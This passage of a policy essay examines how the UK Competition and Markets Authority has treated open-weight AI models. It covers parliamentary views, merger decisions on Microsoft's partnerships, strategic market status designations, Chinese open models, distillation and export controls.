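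Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, whose gradient of release the CMA later reprinted, stressed the difference between openness and access. Researchers may lack the computing power to run a large open model, while basic API access to a closed one may not be enough for their work. She supported risk assessments before release, but said that some risks only become clear once people use a model.

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* that open models widen access and help competition, but could let dangerous capabilities spread beyond anyone's control. Closed models are easier to control, but they make it more likely that a few firms end up with most of the power. The committee noted that each group of developers was seeking rules that suited it, and called for safeguards in the government's technology department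 and the AI Safety Institute against regulatory capture, where an industry gains undue influence over the bodies that oversee it.

The committee wanted the government to review the security implications of open models quickly and to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy. The CMA fully endorsed the competition recommendation (paragraph 4.8). It did not comment there on the security review, which could have supplied the evidence missing from the CMA's own reports.

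In its response to the AI white paper consultation, the government acknowledged that open source benefits innovation, transparency and accountability, but said a balance was needed to mitigate the risks. The CMA reported this at paragraph 4.7 and added that closed models have risks too.

The Lords Communications Committee was not satisfied with the government's reply to its report on large language models. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to the technology secretary on 2 May 2024, and the committee called for more action on copyright and market competition, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. In a later Lords debate, she said AI legislation must not limit open-source development or exclude smaller innovators, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source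 AI*.

### Does open release add to the risk?

The CMA did not try to estimate the extra risk from releasing models openly. Criminals can misuse closed models and ordinary software as well as open models, so the extra risk is the harm they can do only because a model's weights are public.

For scams, the CMA's own example, the extra risk from open models is probably small when a fraudster needs only a few messages. A criminal's request for a polite email about an unpaid delivery fee looks much like a courier's, so a closed provider may not refuse it. The extra risk is greater if the fraudster needs thousands of messages, because a closed provider might notice the pattern and shut down the account.

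Open release could matter much more if closed models had dangerous abilities that their providers managed to restrict, because someone could download an equally capable open model and remove its safeguards. Draief told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the safeguards on some models break very quickly after deployment. Where this is true of closed models, keeping the weights private offers less protection. But a closed provider can fix the weakness for all its users, whereas people who have downloaded an open model can keep using the unfixed version.

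The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought the most immediate security risk was that language models would make existing crimes easier and cheaper. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in damage, and judged one unlikely within three years (by early 2027). However, it could not rule one out and said there were no agreed warning signs. It said wider fears of a global threat to human life were exaggerated.

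That forecast gives only limited reassurance about open models, because a developer cannot recall published weights if the forecast is wrong. The models that firms are willing to publish have also improved, as Meta's plans for Muse Spark 1.2 show.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and her co-authors argued that the risks of open release could outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models. They suggested that developers seek some of the same benefits in other ways, such as by giving selected researchers access. Solaiman's evidence suggests that researchers may not get enough access this way to do their work. Selective access would also not help a retailer that wants an alternative to a paid API.

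The Lords committee's proposal for mandatory safety tests on "high-risk high-impact" models is more useful than the CMA's general call for mitigations. Regulators could apply the tests to open and closed models alike, and could require them before release, while an open developer can still hold the model back. Draief's objection about cost would be serious if every small developer had to pay for the tests. It is weaker if they cover only the most capable models because, as the CMA observed, well-funded firms make many of the open ones.

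## The CMA's later position and the test of its predictions

In March 2025 the CMA addressed open models again, this time with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Will Hayter of the CMA and Stephen Almond of the ICO set out a shared position in a short article for the DRCF, a forum where the UK's digital regulators coordinate their work.

### Neutral between open and closed

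Some businesses had the impression that the regulators preferred certain kinds of release. Hayter and Almond denied this and wrote that, as long as firms comply with the law, the CMA and ICO "do not endorse or oppose a particular approach" and each firm should choose what suits it.

They described a spectrum from "open-access" to "closed-access" models and accepted that a developer may move along it over time. They defined an open-access developer as one that makes "some or all" of a model's key assets, such as its code, weights or data, available to anyone. Read literally, this covers a developer that publishes only the architecture, which makes the definition even less useful for questions about competition than the CMA's 2023 definition.

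Most of the practical advice concerned personal data. If a closed model repeats a private person's home address that it learned from a web page, its developer can block the answer for every customer. Hayter and Almond said developers of closed models might be able to rely on such technical controls, including monitoring through an API, but must also tell deployers enough about the model, its training data and its risks.

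An open developer has no such control over downloaded copies. Hayter and Almond suggested that it could use a licence to bind deployers, but it would have to show that the licence's safeguards are "effective in practice". This is hard to show after a million anonymous downloads, because the developer cannot ask each user what they do with the model, as it could with fifty business customers. Even if the regulators are neutral, the law they enforce is harder for open developers to satisfy if they train on personal data.

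They also said they would be concerned about the opposite abuse, where a business reads data protection law too strictly as an excuse to deny rivals access to data.

The CMA's tone and emphasis had changed since April 2024, when it warned about losing open models, but the two positions are compatible. The 2024 warning was about the market as a whole, while the 2025 article was about what any one firm should do. Hayter and Almond still said that a diversity of models gave the best outcomes for competition and consumers.

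The change of emphasis still matters because developers could produce the market the CMA warned about through choices it does not oppose. This would happen if every developer found it more profitable to keep its models closed, and the CMA has not explained what it would do then. By staying neutral, the CMA also in effect refused a request that Meta's Open Loop programme had made a month earlier, to encourage businesses to adopt open models.

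### What merger control could reach

The CMA had already examined one partnership involving open models. Its decision of 17 May in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) depended on the preliminary question of whether Microsoft had gained enough control over Mistral for the deal to count as a merger. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", the ability to affect how the other company runs its business in the market. The CMA considered four possible sources of this influence.

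| Possible source of influence | What the CMA found |
|---|---|
| Shares and votes | Microsoft had invested €15 million in bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral; it had no board seat and no veto |
| Computing power | Mistral had committed to using Microsoft's Azure cloud, but for a fairly modest part of the computing it had under contract |
| Distribution | Mistral had to offer its flagship commercial models on Azure, but it could also sell them elsewhere and was doing so on Amazon's Bedrock |
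| Joint research | The agreement envisaged possible projects, which were unlikely to give Microsoft influence |

The CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction (paragraph 19), so it did not consider the questions that mattered for open models, such as whether Mistral's free models had restrained Microsoft, or whether customers were worse off when Mistral put its newest models under paid licences.

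According to the decision, neither the computing agreement nor the distribution agreement gave Microsoft influence over Mistral's commercial policy, for example by requiring Microsoft's consent to a course of action (paragraphs 12 and 15). This makes it less likely that Microsoft forced the change. The CMA also said that a computing deal could create material influence if it locked the developer in or restricted how the developer commercialised its intellectual property. That would seem to cover a clause that stopped a developer from publishing its weights, but not a developer's choice to close its models because it needed the revenue.

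The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) also ended without a full investigation, on 5 March 2025, fifteen months after the CMA first invited comments. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA’s Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. A new merger would have required Microsoft to gain a higher level of control, and the CMA decided that the partnership did not qualify.

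OpenAI's main models are closed, but the same rule would apply to an open developer. A large company could gain material influence while the developer was still small, then deepen the relationship for years without triggering another review. The CMA normally has only four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation once the deal is public. Merger control is therefore a weak safeguard against the risk the CMA described in April 2024, that large firms would use partnerships to neutralise future rivals.

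Between these two decisions, the CMA joined the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission in issuing the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). It described much the same three risks as the CMA had in April and proposed three principles: fair dealing, interoperability (the ability of different firms' products to work together) and choice.

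The four agencies' principles did not mention open models, which is a little surprising because the CMA and the Federal Trade Commission had both warned about "open first, closed later". The only remnant of the CMA's Diversity principle was a reference to "diverse products and business models" under the principle of choice. The agencies did promise to scrutinise claims that interoperability requires sacrificing privacy or security. They could have made the same promise about claims that safety requires closed models, which were already being debated. In a press notice, the CMA (2024) added that the statement did not alter its merger reviews of AI partnerships.

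### From open models to AI agents

From mid-2025 to early December 2026, the CMA appears to have made no new statement on open models. Much of its work on technology companies in this period used new powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act allows the CMA to designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. Once it has designated a firm, the CMA can consider targeted rules for it.

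The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) led to Google's designation on 10 October 2025. Google handled more than 90% of UK searches. Although ChatGPT received over a billion UK queries in June 2025, the CMA found that Google's power was entrenched. Rivals, including AI assistants, faced obstacles such as Google's distribution agreements, its data, and its influence over how people reach search through Android and Chrome (paragraphs 1.23 to 1.25).

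An open model would not remove these obstacles, because a new search company would still need data and a way to reach users. The CMA left Google's Gemini assistant out of the designation for the time being, because the evidence on how people used it was mixed and the assistant sector was small and changing fast (paragraph 1.18).

In 2026 the CMA turned to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by switching energy supplier. Its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) confirmed that the six foundation model principles were still relevant and warned about "closed ecosystems", meaning that customers cannot take their data, preferences or agent's memory to another provider. Open weights do not solve that problem, because a company could build its agent on an open-weight model and still refuse to let customers export their shopping history. An agent that runs on a closed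 model could be easy to leave if it let customers export everything. The CMA's new focus makes sense for consumers, who rarely download weights, but it does less for deployers that want an alternative to a paid API.

The CMA's work on Microsoft could help those deployers more. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, proposed to designate Microsoft in business software. The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027. Digital Watch's *CMA opens Strategic Market Status investigation into Microsoft business software* reported that the investigation would examine how well competing AI services can integrate with that software. If the CMA required better integration, an employer could more easily replace Microsoft's Copilot with an assistant built on an open model.

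Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026. The CMA (2026) responded the same day with a statement focused on consumer protection, reminding businesses that they must describe such products clearly and offer fair terms, as with any other product.

The CMA's priorities had also changed. Cardell (2026), in *Reimagining competition*, said in February that the CMA would pursue competition to support economic growth and household prosperity, and "not competition for its own sake". Direct support for open models came from the government instead. *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding in June 2026 to give open-source AI developers access to computing power. This addresses one of the CMA's 2024 concerns.

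### A gap of months, and new suppliers

In 2023 the CMA argued that open models could restrain closed ones without matching them. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. This delay hardly matters to the retailer in the earlier example, because an open model that can sort customer emails this year can still sort them next year. A software company whose competitors use the best available model may not be able to wait.

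The CMA had foreseen both kinds of customer and was right not to treat the frontier as the only place where competition happens. But it did not know how many customers would insist on the best model, and that number cannot be inferred from the length of the lag.

The CMA was less successful at predicting where good open models would come from. Much of its 2023 evidence concerned small teams that had fine-tuned Meta's models for a few hundred dollars. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. The CMA was right that supply would depend on developers with enough money to pre-train models, but it mostly discussed whether they could fund the work and would keep sharing it. It gave little attention to what would happen if most of these developers were in one foreign country.

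A Chinese model that runs on the retailer's own machines can limit API prices just as well as an American one. But the supply of Chinese models also depends on the Chinese government, and demand for them depends on whether other governments let businesses use them. In her February speech, Cardell asked which dependencies a resilient economy could tolerate. The question fits open models well, but she did not apply it to them.

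### Closing, and sometimes reopening

The CMA's fear that developers would restrict later models proved justified, first at Mistral and then at Meta.

Neither case closely matches "open first, closed later" as the Federal Trade Commission described it. That tactic relies on customers who cannot leave. Businesses that had built products on Llama lost Meta as a supplier of future models, but they could switch to other developers' open models.

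Meta then partly reversed course with its plans for Muse Spark 1.2. The CMA had paid much more attention to firms closing their models than to firms reopening them. Competition between open developers is a plausible reason for a firm to reopen its models, because if Meta's models are closed and a rival's are free, outside developers will improve the rival's. If that is right, having a range of open suppliers protects customers more than a promise from any one of them.

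### Who uses open models

In April 2024, the CMA could not tell how widely businesses were using smaller or specialised models. Better evidence came on 20 November 2026, when the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models for their low price, adaptability and quality. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

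In 2023 the CMA had given almost exactly these reasons for switching. The chairs regard the trend as a security risk, so they had a motive to make it look large, and we can't tell from a few well-known American companies how many British ones have done the same. Still, the examples are much stronger evidence than Vicuna's test scores, because these companies had paid alternatives and chose open models for real work. The examples do not show whether closed providers cut their prices in response, which is the most important evidence still missing for the CMA's theory.

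The chairs also warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years. If so, the CMA underestimated how dependent a business can become on a model it is free to copy. A company that has fine-tuned an open model and built its software around it may find it about as hard to leave as an API. The chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Such a ban would weaken open models as a constraint in the sectors it covered, at least until American developers caught up.

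### Distillation and export controls

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, as Vicuna's makers did with ChatGPT's answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

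How much this matters for the supply of open models depends on how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed US official who said that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. If the official is right and American companies find a way to stop distillation, the lag could grow well beyond a few months, and open models would do less to hold down API prices. The effect would be smaller if distillation is only one of several factors.

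The CMA mentioned OpenAI's terms against building rival models in 2023, but it did not decide whether they harm competition. Such terms make it harder for rivals to catch up, but without them a developer may invest less in pre-training, because others can copy the result cheaply. The CMA treated the issue as a contractual detail, but it has since become a dispute between governments.

China may also restrict supply. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until the government adopts a final list, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the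 Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but leaves out access through websites, apps and APIs. A Chinese developer could therefore sell API access to a restricted model abroad without a licence, but would need a licence, even if a simplified one, to publish the weights. That gives developers a modest reason to keep their best models closed. The CMA had considered that a company might stop publishing its models for commercial reasons, but not that a government might make the decision for it. Under the draft, a British business would keep the models it already has, but it might have little warning that the next version would not arrive.
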